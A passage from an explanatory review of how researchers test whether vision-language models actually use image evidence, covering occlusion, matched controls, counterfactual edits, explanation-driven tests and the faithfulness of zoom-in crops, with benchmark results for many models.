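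A low FPVG score can reflect predictable answers as well as poor grounding. Suppose 90% of the hydrants in a test are red, and a model names every visible hydrant's color correctly but says "red" when it can't see one. The model fails FPVG on every red hydrant, because its answer is the same with and without the evidence, and passes only on the other 10%. Comprehensiveness would be slightly more informative, because covering a red hydrant would lower the probability of "red" from nearly 1 to about 0.9 if the model's probabilities matched the frequencies.

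Questions whose right answer is "no" cause a similar problem. If the question is "Is there a blue hydrant?" and the hydrant is red, the answer is "no," and it stays "no" if the hydrant is removed. *When Evidence Vanishes* (Lan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how common this can be. One of its tests asks whether hard exudates, which are fatty deposits, are present in a given region of a retina photograph. The right answer is "no" for 537 of the 918 questions, and one model got 411 of those right. When the researchers blacked out the region, the model answered "no" to all but two of the 537, so at least 409 correct answers stayed the same. FPVG's rule would fail all of these. For questions like this, Lan, Ma and colleagues average the loss of support only over cases where the deposits are present.

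The annotations can also be incomplete. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the color of a soccer player's jersey, where the dataset marks one player but the picture also shows teammates in the same jersey. A model that read the color from the marked player can read it from a teammate once that player is removed, and so fail the test. Avoiding this requires annotators to find every region that shows the answer, so that all of them can be removed.

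### How much of the picture can a tester cover?

Newer vision-language models take image patches as input instead of a list of objects, so testers usually cover pixels. In May 2026, Lan, Walter and colleagues did this in *Seeing without Looking* with seven open models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

Lan, Walter and colleagues started from a surprising result on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. When they discarded three quarters of the image tokens, which are the lists of numbers that the language model receives from the vision encoder, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B fell by only about 3%. They point out that the encoder has already mixed information between patches by then, so the remaining tokens may still describe the discarded parts of the picture. In one encoder they measured, tokens from different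 parts of the image became more alike in the deeper layers, which fits this explanation.

They then changed the picture itself, before the encoder saw it. At one level they blacked out the top half, and at the next they also blacked out the bottom left quarter. In other versions they blended the picture with random noise, at 50% or 75% noise. For the condition they call "no image," they sent an entirely black picture, because some of the models require an image. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy was typical:

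| Qwen3-VL-32B | Original | Half black | Three quarters black | 50% noise | 75% noise | All black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 96% | 87% | 81% | 89% | 60% | 50% |
| A-OKVQA | 90% | 79% | 72% | 78% | 73% | 51% |
| MME | 92% | 86% | 81% | 85% | 81% | 54% |

When given an all-black picture, the seven models scored between 50% and 57% on POPE, where guessing gives 50%, so they did use the images. But Lan, Walter and colleagues argue that accuracy falls too little for the amount of damage to the images, and that accuracy overstates how much the models rely on fine detail.

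The POPE results support a weaker version of that claim. Covering three quarters of the pixels lowered the scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B by 18 points each, far more than discarding three quarters of the tokens at random did. Random removal leaves part of almost every object, while a large black area can hide an object completely. However, an object in the uncovered quarter is as visible as before.

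Overall accuracy also understates the effect of covering the picture, because half of the POPE questions ask about objects that are not in it, so the correct answer is "no." In a version of the test that allowed the reply "unknown," Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 77% when three quarters of the picture was black. Its accuracy on the "yes" questions fell from 95% to 58%, but it still got 96% of the "no" questions right.

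The "unknown" option made little difference when the picture was all black. Six of the models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. These low rates are less worrying because "no" is a correct answer to whether a black picture contains a spoon.

### Covering just the object

Lan, Walter and colleagues also covered only the object named in the question. GPT-5 extracted the name, one program located the object, and another outlined it. The researchers then blacked out either the object's exact pixels or the whole box around it. They did this only for questions whose right answer was "yes," so a model that relied on seeing the object should say "yes" less often once it was covered.

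| Share of "yes" answers on POPE | Original | Object's pixels black | Whole box black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% |

Part of the difference between the last two columns comes from the object's outline. A black shape exactly like a hydrant, standing on a curb, is good evidence of a hydrant, and much better evidence than a black rectangle. But even with the whole box covered, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered "yes" to 84% of the questions, presumably because the rest of the scene made the object likely. The same covers had a larger effect on MME, where Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 83% to 59% with the pixels covered and to 28% with the box covered.

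Counting answers misses smaller effects. For a finer measure, Lan, Walter and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the two possible replies:

margin = log P("yes") − log P("no")

The answer flips only when the margin falls below zero, so support for it can weaken a great deal first. For the one unnamed model in the detailed table, the average margin was 4.56 with the original pictures, or odds of about 96 to 1 in favor of "yes." It fell to 2.20 (about 9 to 1) with the object's pixels covered, 1.14 (about 3 to 1) with the box covered, and −0.14 (close to even odds) with an all-black picture. Covering the object's pixels lowered the margin on 86% of the questions.

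FPVG and every other test that counts changed answers can miss evidence that contributed to an answer if other evidence was enough to keep the answer the same.

### Matched controls

A matched control, here a cover of the same size over an irrelevant region, lets a tester separate the loss of evidence from the general effect of covering something:

specific effect = drop with the evidence covered − drop with the control region covered

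Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, made this comparison in October with InstructBLIP, a model from 2023. They used 2,000 test questions, half of which cannot be answered from the image. After the model answered each question, a detection program looked for the object the question was about, and the researchers filled that region with the image's average color. The model's confidence in its original answer fell by an average of 0.143, compared with 0.026 when they covered a random region of the same size. The difference, 0.117, is the effect of covering that region specifically, and it accounts for most of the loss.

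Kim and colleagues then tested whether the size of the loss could separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It scored 0.5004, where 0.5 is chance. A model can depend on the right object without having enough information to answer. For example, if someone asks what year a hydrant was installed, the model may invent a date from the hydrant's style. Covering the hydrant would make the model less confident in that date, even though the photograph never showed when the hydrant was installed.

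The method found a usable region for only 54.7% of the questions. It left the other images unchanged, so those questions had a loss of zero. This weakens the test, but probably not enough to hide a useful signal. If the loss had scored 0.60 on the questions with a usable region, and such regions were equally common among answerable and unanswerable questions, the overall score would have been about 0.53. Newer models may still give a different result.

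A loss of confidence may better predict whether an answer can be trusted. *VAUQ* (2026) has a model evaluate its own answers partly by covering areas of the image. Covering the annotated evidence gave better results than blanking the whole picture, and covering random areas gave worse ones.

In the other October study, the one with retina photographs, Lan, Ma and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They trained the first to answer correctly and copy the answer probabilities of a larger model. They trained the second the same way, but also taught it to give less support to a correct "yes" when they blacked out the relevant region. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 80.5% and 80.4%.

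| Share of "yes" answers | Original | Region in question black | Random region black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 23.0% | 46.5% |
| Training on covered regions | 49.3% | 5.4% | 48.0% |

The two models are similarly accurate, but the covering test shows a clear difference between them. Covering random regions hardly changed either model's answers, so the results in the middle column aren't just a reaction to black patches.

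In another of their tests, the control changed the conclusion more. The question was whether surgical instruments blocked the center of a video frame. When the researchers blacked out the instruments, the accuracy of the model trained on covered regions fell from 73% to 34%. When they blacked out a random region of the same size, it fell to 50%, so more than half of the 39-point drop could have come from covering anything at all. The control isn't perfectly irrelevant, though, because a random cover may also hide the center of the frame, which the model needs to see to answer the question.

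Using only one control region per question makes the comparison noisy, since a random region may fall on empty sky or on a face. *Evidence-RL* uses several, which shows how much the response varies across irrelevant regions and whether the response to the evidence region stands out from that variation.

### Is the model reacting to a strange picture?

Training data contains few photographs with black rectangles in them. The answer could therefore change because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. The model might also treat the rectangle as an object, such as a sign or a box.

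Matched controls partly address this objection because, as Kim and colleagues note, the control picture contains an equally strange rectangle. But the two rectangles may not be equally disruptive, since one in the middle of a busy scene hides more edges and context than one over an empty wall.

Another reply is to test whether the result holds with a different kind of cover. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) mostly used blur, which leaves no sharp-edged patch. Zhang measured how much blurring the relevant region shifted the model's next-word probabilities, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and called a question "insensitive" if the shift was below 0.05. For 200 questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% were insensitive to blur and 42.0% to an opaque cover, so the kind of cover hardly mattered. When Zhang blurred the whole picture, only 6% were insensitive.

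Across six open models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of questions were insensitive to blurring the region containing the evidence. Zhang interprets this as a sign that models often do not use the visual information they encode. On a sample of insensitive questions, a simple classifier using the vision encoders' output could distinguish blurred from clean images 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' most likely word changed on only 2% to 11% of the questions.

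For some questions, these results may have a less dramatic explanation. A blurred red hydrant is still red, so a model that reads its color carefully should give the same answer. The encoder can register the blur even if it removed nothing needed to answer the question. The threshold also allows some change, so a question would still count as insensitive if the blur lowered the model's probability of "yes" from 90% to 79%.

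Lan, Ma and colleagues tried three covers on the same retina questions: black, blur and inpainting, which fills the region by extending the surrounding pixels into it. The table gives the average drop in the margin between the right answer and the wrong one for questions where the deposits were present.

| Average fall in margin | Black | Blurred | Inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
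| Training on covered regions | 2.07 | 1.22 | 1.17 |

For the model with ordinary training, the three covers had similar effects, and black and inpainted covers in random places had almost none. The unfamiliar look of a black patch therefore explains little of the model's response, which answers the objection well, at least for this model and these pictures. However, inpainting has a different weakness, since it can add new content. If the program replaces the hydrant with plausible sidewalk, the question "What color is the hydrant?" no longer makes sense.

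People can provide another reference point, since covered pictures are strange to them too. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, covered about a third of each of 200 pictures, in three different positions. They asked people and nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, to describe what was happening. For each picture, they checked whether the covers that most changed a model's description also most changed people's. The most recent models made few other errors but still sometimes depended on different regions than people did. Each comparison rests on only three covers, so the result for any one picture is rough. The study also tested descriptions, and a model may describe a scene well using a different part of it than people do.

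The most thorough reply is to make covered pictures familiar to the network. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as a test of heat maps and called it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain." The tester covers the areas that a heat map ranks highest, in both the training and test pictures, and then trains a new network on the covered training pictures. If the new network is much less accurate, unfamiliarity with covered pictures can't be the reason, so the covers must have removed information it needed.

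But the retrained network is not the one whose answers the tester wanted to explain. It may learn to use clues that the original ignored, such as the paint that often marks the curb beside a hydrant. ROAR therefore measures how well a network can learn to answer from the remaining pixels, rather than what the original network used. Retraining a large vision-language model for each kind of cover would also be very expensive.

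Training on covered pictures can also teach a model to react to the cover itself. Lan, Ma and colleagues used only black covers when they trained their model this way, and they always trained it to lower its support for "yes" when it saw one. Its response to covering fell by about 44% when they switched from black covers to inpainting, compared with 11% for the model with ordinary training. Some of the specially trained model's apparent dependence on the evidence was therefore probably a learned reaction to black patches over the region in question.

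## Does the answer change when the evidence is edited?

Recoloring the hydrant blue reveals more than covering it, because the picture stays complete and the tester can check for a specific new answer, not just whether the model stops saying "red." The edit also exposes a language prior. Because the question doesn't change, a model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times and is right at most once.

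Editing the image also directly exposes a model's reliance on a language prior. The question is worded the same way both times, so a model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and gets at most one right.

A tester can also edit something irrelevant to the question, such as changing the taxi from yellow to green. The answer about the hydrant should still be "red." A model that changes its answer after both kinds of edit may be taking the color from the wrong object, or its answers may be unstable.

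### Early paired tests

Goyal and colleagues built the VQA v2 dataset, released in 2017, by having people look for pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers. These were separate photographs, so they differed in many details besides the evidence.

Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, made their pairs with a program that erases an object from an image and fills the gap with plausible background. In one set, it erased objects that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, so the answer should stay the same. In the other, it erased one of the objects to be counted, so the answer should drop by one.

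| Model | Accuracy on originals, first set | Answer changed after an irrelevant removal | Count did not drop by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 60.2% | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Network with attention | 70.3% | 7.9% | 78.4% |
| Network built from modules | 66.0% | 6.5% | 78.9% |

The most accurate model was not the most stable. Some answers changed from wrong to right. After a pink umbrella was removed from one picture, models that had named the wrong color for a balloon got it right, presumably because they had been taking the color from the umbrella. Faulty edits explain few of the changed answers. Three people checked nearly 5,000 edits that had changed at least one model's answer, and all three agreed 91% of the time that the original answer still held. The counting results are weaker evidence about grounding, because the models counted correctly in only 39% to 50% of the original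 pictures.

*SwapMix* (2022) replaces the numbers that represent an irrelevant object inside the model with those of an object from another picture, without changing any pixels. If the answer to a question about a hydrant changes when the numbers for a taxi in the same picture are replaced with a bicycle's, the model was relying on the taxi.

### Pair accuracy and collapse rate

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) provides 687 pairs of pictures, mostly puzzles and diagrams. Both pictures in a pair come with the same question, but the right answer is different for each. The edits change the number of objects, their appearance or labels, their positions, or a rule shown in the picture. For example, a weight's label changes from 8 kg to 4 kg, or a mirror turns so that a laser beam ends somewhere else.

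For 515 pairs, a program stored a complete description of the scene, worked out the answer, changed one detail, worked out the new answer and drew both pictures. The other 172 pairs started from problems in MathVision, a collection of visual math questions. Zhu and colleagues dropped questions where replacing the picture with noise barely changed a model's probabilities for the answer options. A model then listed the details that mattered, people corrected the list where necessary, and an image generator made the edit. People rejected finished pairs with blur, bad edges or an unclear new answer.

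The benchmark has two main scores:

pair accuracy = pairs with both answers right ÷ all pairs

collapse rate = pairs with one answer right and the same answer twice ÷ pairs with at least one answer right

Five invented pairs show how they work:

| Question | Right answers | Model's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the hydrant? | Red, blue | Red, blue | Both right |
| How many cars are parked? | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | One right, same answer twice |
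| Which side of the hydrant is the mailbox on? | Left, right | Left, left | One right, same answer twice |
| What number is on the taxi? | 27, 72 | 27, 22 | One right, answer changed |
| How many windows does the shop have? | 8, 9 | 7, 7 | Both wrong |

The model gets both answers right on one of the five pairs, so its pair accuracy is 20%. It gets at least one right on four pairs and gives the same answer to both pictures on two of those, so its collapse rate is 50%. The collapse rate leaves out the shop windows, because a model that can't count them in either picture may be repeating a mistake rather than ignoring the change. Ordinary accuracy, over all ten pictures, is also 50%.

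A model that ignored the pictures would have a pair accuracy of 0% and a collapse rate of 100%. But a low collapse rate alone does not show good grounding. If every question had four options, a model that guessed at random on each picture would have a collapse rate of about 29%, since its guesses would seldom match, and a pair accuracy of about 6%.

### How the two scores separate

Zhu and colleagues tested 24 models in May 2026, asking about each of the two pictures in a separate conversation. In this table, the three columns after pair accuracy are calculated from the published pair accuracy, collapse rate and accuracy on single pictures.

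| Model | Both right (pair accuracy) | One right, answer changed | One right, same answer twice | Both wrong | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 6% | 7% | 6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 6% | 5% | 10% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 17% | 11% | 14% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3% | 13% | 22% | 19% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 24% | 2% | 32% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2% | 13% | 26% | 52% | 53.0% |

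Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate of all 24 models, but its pair accuracy was about half that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had the highest. GPT-5-mini's pair accuracy was close to Kimi's, but its errors were different. When GPT-5-mini got only one picture in a pair right, it usually gave the same answer for the other one, whereas Kimi almost always changed its answer but still got the other one wrong.

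A model can change its answer in response to an edit and still be wrong because it misreads the edited image. If a fourth car appears and the model's count goes from three to five, the new car probably affected the answer, but the model still can't count the cars reliably. The model may also have been guessing both times and produced different answers. Some of Kimi's changes may instead be replies that hit the length limit before giving an answer. These count as wrong but never as repeats, and Zhu and colleagues warn that this lowers the collapse rate of models whose replies are often cut off.

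To check for unstable answers, the researchers also gave five models pictures with edits of the same size in irrelevant places. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 81% and 40%, so many of its changes after relevant edits may have had little to do with the evidence.

Training a model to work on the image while it reasons did not help much. Five models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use operations such as cropping had collapse rates of 43% to 53%, compared with 53% for the original.

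### Showing both pictures in one conversation

Zhu and colleagues also asked ten of the models about the original picture and then, in the same conversation, about the edited one. Pair accuracy fell for nine of them, though by very different amounts.

| Pair accuracy | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2% | 49.3% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 59.7% | 21.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.5% | 27.2% |
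| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 69.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 31.0% |

The model's first answer is now part of its input when it answers again, so it can repeat that answer without using the new picture. The earlier answer acts like a language prior supplied by the conversation. A person who moves something and sends a new photograph in the same chat could get an outdated answer.

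The drop may have other causes. The first picture is still in the conversation, so a model could answer about the wrong one. The limit on reply length also appears to have been lower, at 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096, which would cut off more answers. But cut-off replies can't explain repeated answers, and Qwen3.6-Plus repeated its first answer in 39% of the pairs that counted toward this measure.

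### Edits that contradict what is usually true

A weight of 4 kg is as ordinary as one of 8 kg, but other benchmarks choose edits that make the right answer unusual, so that prior knowledge suggests the wrong one. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fifth leg to mammals, a third leg to birds and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They tested Gemini-2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

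| Average accuracy of five models | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 100% | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | 100% | 6.1% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 100% | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | 100% | 26.3% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 100% | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | 78.0% | 23.7% |
| A grid with one cell that breaks the pattern | no original | 22.4% |

The perfect scores come from a small check on unedited pictures, which confirmed that the models knew the subjects. When the models got an edited picture wrong, they mostly gave the usual answer. For animals, 94% of all replies gave the normal number of legs. The paper's headline accuracy of 17% includes both familiar and altered illusions. The average accuracy on the six counting tasks alone is 11%.

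GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested separately, scored 31% overall. It counted chess pieces correctly 85% of the time but animal legs only 5% of the time.

The extra legs were easy to see. People who looked at an edited animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time. Molmo-72B, an open model trained to point at things, got 90% of the animals right when it pointed before answering. The background also seems to trigger the usual answer, since removing it raised the five models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%.

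*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) introduces PriVE-Bench, which covers a different set of subjects. For the medical pictures, the researchers replaced the tumor in a brain scan with the same tumor as it appears in another type of MRI scan. The model should notice that the tumor doesn't match the surrounding tissue. The table averages results for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and six open models.

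| | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited pictures | Usual answer given for edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an expected part is there | 84.2% | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| Number of parts or objects | 83.1% | 17.0% | 77.9% |
| Fashion logos and patterns | 66.1% | 29.5% | 68.4% |
| Common objects | 85.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans | 53.4% | 34.6% | 59.2% |

These scores are not directly comparable with the previous ones, because PriVE-Bench's prompts state the usual fact before asking the question. Sun and colleagues call this a stress test, and it measures how well a model resists a hint in the prompt as well as its own knowledge. The averages also hide cases where an edit that breaks a convention didn't make the questions harder. GPT-5, for example, scored higher on edited common objects (85%) than on the originals (73%).

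Sun and colleagues also gave the models two kinds of enlarged view of the edited part. The better kind raised accuracy on edited pictures by 12 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 5 points for GPT-5, but lowered it for five of the six open models.

### Did the model miss the evidence or overrule it?

To count five legs on a dog, a model has to base its answer on the legs in the image and also accept a count that conflicts with what it has learned about dogs. These benchmarks therefore test both grounding and resistance to prior knowledge, and a wrong answer doesn't show which one the model lacked.

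A model could even use the picture sensibly and still give the usual answer. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs and the rest show four, and a model's visual reading of the number is right 99% of the time. When the reading is "five," the chance that the dog really has five legs is

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%

The picture has made five legs about 100 times more likely, but "four" is still the more likely answer. A test that scores only the final answer would show no effect. This defense is weak for pictures this clear, which people rarely get wrong, but stronger when the evidence is small or blurred.

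Vo and colleagues examined one small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to find where it lost the information. A simple classifier using the output of the model's vision encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy. The full model's accuracy was 50%, which is chance, and it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

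That reading is plausible, but if only the five-legged animals went through an extra round of editing, the classifier may have learned to recognize traces of the editing instead of legs. A comparison with plain rectangles, which have no usual number, avoids this problem. The classifier scored 99% on the rectangles and the full model scored 66%. So the model had trouble using what its encoder detected even when prior knowledge could not interfere, though less trouble than it had with animals.

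An expectation can come from the rest of the image as well as from training. Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so no model could have memorized the right pattern, yet 43% of the answers matched what the surrounding cells suggested.

For a cleaner test of grounding, the correct answers before and after the edit should be about equally common. Changing the car behind the hydrant from red to white meets this standard, but recoloring the hydrant blue doesn't, because blue hydrants are uncommon.

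### Editing what the model says it used

In all these tests, someone other than the model decides which evidence to edit. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, let the model's own explanation decide. Their method has five steps:

1. Ask the model a question about a picture, then ask it to explain its answer.
2. Have a language model pick out up to two visual details that the explanation relies on.
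3. Have an image editor change one of these details.
4. Check that the edit worked and left the rest of the picture mostly alone.
5. Ask the model again for an answer and an explanation, and have a language model judge both.

If there is a second detail, the editor changes it too, keeping the first edit. In one example, a model based its answer on the strings of a racket. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, but the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings.

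The judge gives the answer 1 if it makes sense for the edited picture and 0 if it doesn't, and scores the explanation the same way:

score for one edit = answer score × explanation score

A model's overall score is an average of these products. For example, a model scores 0.5 on a question if its answer and explanation both pass after one edit, but after the next it gives an acceptable answer and cites something that is no longer there.

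A model can give the same answer after the evidence is edited and still earn full marks. Suppose it recognizes a car by its headlights, tires and windshield. If the headlights are edited out, the tires and windshield are still enough to identify the car, so "car" remains a good answer, but the model must stop citing the headlights in its explanation.

Ding and colleagues tested six models on 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relationships. Scores ranged from 0.44 for Gemma3-27B to 0.60 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. After the first edit, 58% to 71% of answers passed, depending on the model, but only 46% to 62% of explanations did. The models therefore sometimes gave an acceptable answer but supported it with evidence that the edit had removed or altered.

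The judge seems reliable on clear cases. Two people scored 100 edits for Gemini-2.5-Flash and agreed on 88, and the judge gave the same score on 83 of those. But replacing the judge, which also picks the details to edit, lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's score from 0.61 to 0.53 with one image editor and from 0.60 to 0.54 with another. The first drop is larger than most gaps between neighboring models, so small differences in rank are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

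Models also face different edits, and one that cites large, obvious details may get easier edits than one that cites a small label. Passing is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, since a model could say "car" by default and then mention whatever car parts are still visible. Ding and colleagues therefore treat a failure as evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but a pass only as the absence of a detected problem.

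### When the edit is at fault

Image-editing models can also default to the familiar version of an object. Vo and colleagues report that Gemini-2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five. If a tester didn't notice, a model that correctly counted four rings would be marked wrong, so Vo and colleagues reviewed every generated picture by hand.

Even a successful edit can leave blur or odd edges, so a model might change its answer because the hydrant looks artificial rather than because it looks blue. The 515 pairs that a program drew for VisualFLIP avoid this problem because neither picture is an edited copy of the other. For the other 172 pairs, Zhu and colleagues relied on people to spot flaws and did not measure the flaws themselves.

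A change can also be too small for the model to detect. The five models in the study by Vo and colleagues were right about 18% of the edited shoe logos but only 0.4% of the car logos, which take up much less of the picture. In VisualFLIP, the collapse rate fell as Zhu and colleagues changed more of the relevant objects in counting and spatial tasks. Some collapses therefore come from failing to detect the change rather than from not using the evidence. Higher resolution may not help, though, since tripling the width and height of the pictures in the study by Vo and colleagues raised average accuracy only from 15% to 18%.

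Finally, an editor may change more than it was supposed to. If it repaints the curb along with the hydrant, a new answer no longer shows that the model used the hydrant. Ding and colleagues check for this by outlining the target and comparing the pictures before and after the edit. They accept an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. The second limit is generous, since it allows more than a quarter of the background to change. The check agreed with one person's judgments of whether edits were valid 90% of the time and with another's 95% of the time. A matched control, in which the same program edits an irrelevant object, gives a rough idea of how many of the other changes were accidents.

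## Do the crops and descriptions in a model's reasoning support its answer?

Some vision-language models zoom in on parts of an image before they answer. For example, a model asked what a distant worker's glove is made of writes a few sentences of reasoning, then requests a crop by giving the coordinates of a box. A program cuts that box out of the original image, enlarges it and adds it to the conversation, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's o3 brought this method, called "thinking with images," into wide use in 2025. DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and Mini-o3, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, use the same method. They are open models, so researchers can inspect and alter their crops.

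A model can answer from the full image whatever its crop shows, because the full image stays in the conversation. The crop therefore may not be the evidence behind the answer, even though it comes before the answer and the model receives its pixels as new input.

### Does the crop contain the target?

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, November 2025) checked the crops that models made on V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. GPT-4o received each question with a crop and judged whether the crop showed the object or region the question was about. If a model made several crops, one that showed any target object was enough. This standard was met for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's.

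Hou and colleagues call the remaining cases unfaithful and suggest that models often guess from cues such as the answer options. The check can't show whether a model guessed, because the model may have seen the right glove in the full photograph even if it then cropped the wrong worker. It may also have settled on "rubber" before cropping the right glove.

They also trained their own model, CodeV, with an extra reward for useful crops. The judge that assigns this reward receives the question and the crop but not the model's reasoning, so the model can't earn the reward with persuasive text. CodeV's crops contained the target more often than those of the other two models, with no loss of accuracy.

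### Wrong crops and planted errors

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answer depends on the crops and text in its reasoning. In one test, they kept the text but replaced each crop with another region of the same image whose box had an IoU below 0.1 with the original. In a separate test, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o plant one error in the text, such as changing the target's color to one of the wrong options. The model then completed its answer.

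| Change in accuracy on V* | Wrong crops | Error in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 points | −13.09 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.64 points | −8.20 points |
| Liu and colleagues' own model | −3.66 points | −17.80 points |

They used McNemar's test to check whether such changes could be due to chance. The test counts only the questions that a model got right one time and wrong the other. If the crops made no difference, each of these changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The published figures for DeepEyes are consistent with four answers changing from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. Six coin tosses split at least that unevenly 69% of the time, so the result is not significant. For the planted errors, the corresponding probability was about 0.01%.

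Six changes in 191 questions make a large effect of the crops unlikely, although a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that they had no effect. Replacing the crops with random noise, or masking the target inside them, had similarly small effects on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner.

The comparison between the two columns is less reliable because a planted error supports a particular wrong answer, while a wrong crop usually shows something irrelevant and supports no answer. A fairer match for the planted error would be a crop edited so that the glove is visibly leather, but the table doesn't show how DeepEyes would respond to one.

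### Relevant crops and sufficient crops

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the crops in two ways. For relevance, GPT-4o checks whether the crops support everything in the model's answer to the question. For sufficiency, GPT-4o answers the question from the crops alone, and the crops pass if its answer is correct. A crop can be sufficient but not relevant, for example if it clearly shows a rubber glove but the model answers "leather."

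| V* | Relevance, GPT-4o | Relevance, people | Sufficiency, GPT-4o | Sufficiency, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 50.0% | 53.6% | 59.4% | 56.5% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 26.2% | 37.2% | 41.0% | 43.7% |
| Liu and colleagues' own model | 61.3% | 69.6% | 75.9% | 71.7% |

The judge agreed with human labels on about 90% of individual cases. But its relevance scores are too low for all three models, and the error for Pixel-Reasoner is large enough to matter.

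DeepEyes's crops were relevant for 76% of questions about one object's attributes but only 10% of questions about the relative position of two objects. It usually makes a single crop, covering less than 1% of the image on average, which will rarely contain both objects. Yet it answered 87% of the position questions correctly, so it must have got most of those answers from something other than the crop, probably the full image.

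The third model in the table comes from a training method that rewards sufficient crops. A response earns the usual rewards for a correct answer and proper format, plus

crop reward = 0.5 × sufficiency × (average crop size ÷ this response's crop size)

Sufficiency is 1 if a larger model can answer correctly from the crops alone and 0 otherwise. The average covers several responses to the same question, so smaller crops earn a higher reward. Without the size term, the model learned to "crop" the entire image, typically twice.

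The method made the crops much better but increased the model's dependence on them only a little. About three quarters of its crops were sufficient, but with wrong crops, only seven of 191 answers changed from right to wrong, and none changed from wrong to right. The effect was small, though statistically significant because every change was in the same direction. The reward favors crops that another model could use but does not require the trained model to use them.

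### Was the crop ignored or just unnecessary?

If DeepEyes can read the glove in the full image, it still has the information it needs when the crop is wrong. The null result therefore shows that the answer rarely depends on the crop, but the answer could still be grounded, since the model may have used the right part of the full image.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) add the missing comparison and test more models in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*. In August 2026, they tested six models on V* without cropping, with real crops, and with each crop replaced by a random region of the same shape. They had the models write new reasoning in response to the random crops because, they note, replaying the old text could leak what the real crops had shown.

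| Accuracy on V* | No cropping | Real crops | Wrong crops | Wrong crops, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | not needed |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | not needed |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | not needed |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |

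DeepEyes is as accurate without cropping as with it, which fits the explanation that it doesn't need the crops. Thyme made only about one crop for every ten questions, so its result provides little evidence about whether crops are needed.

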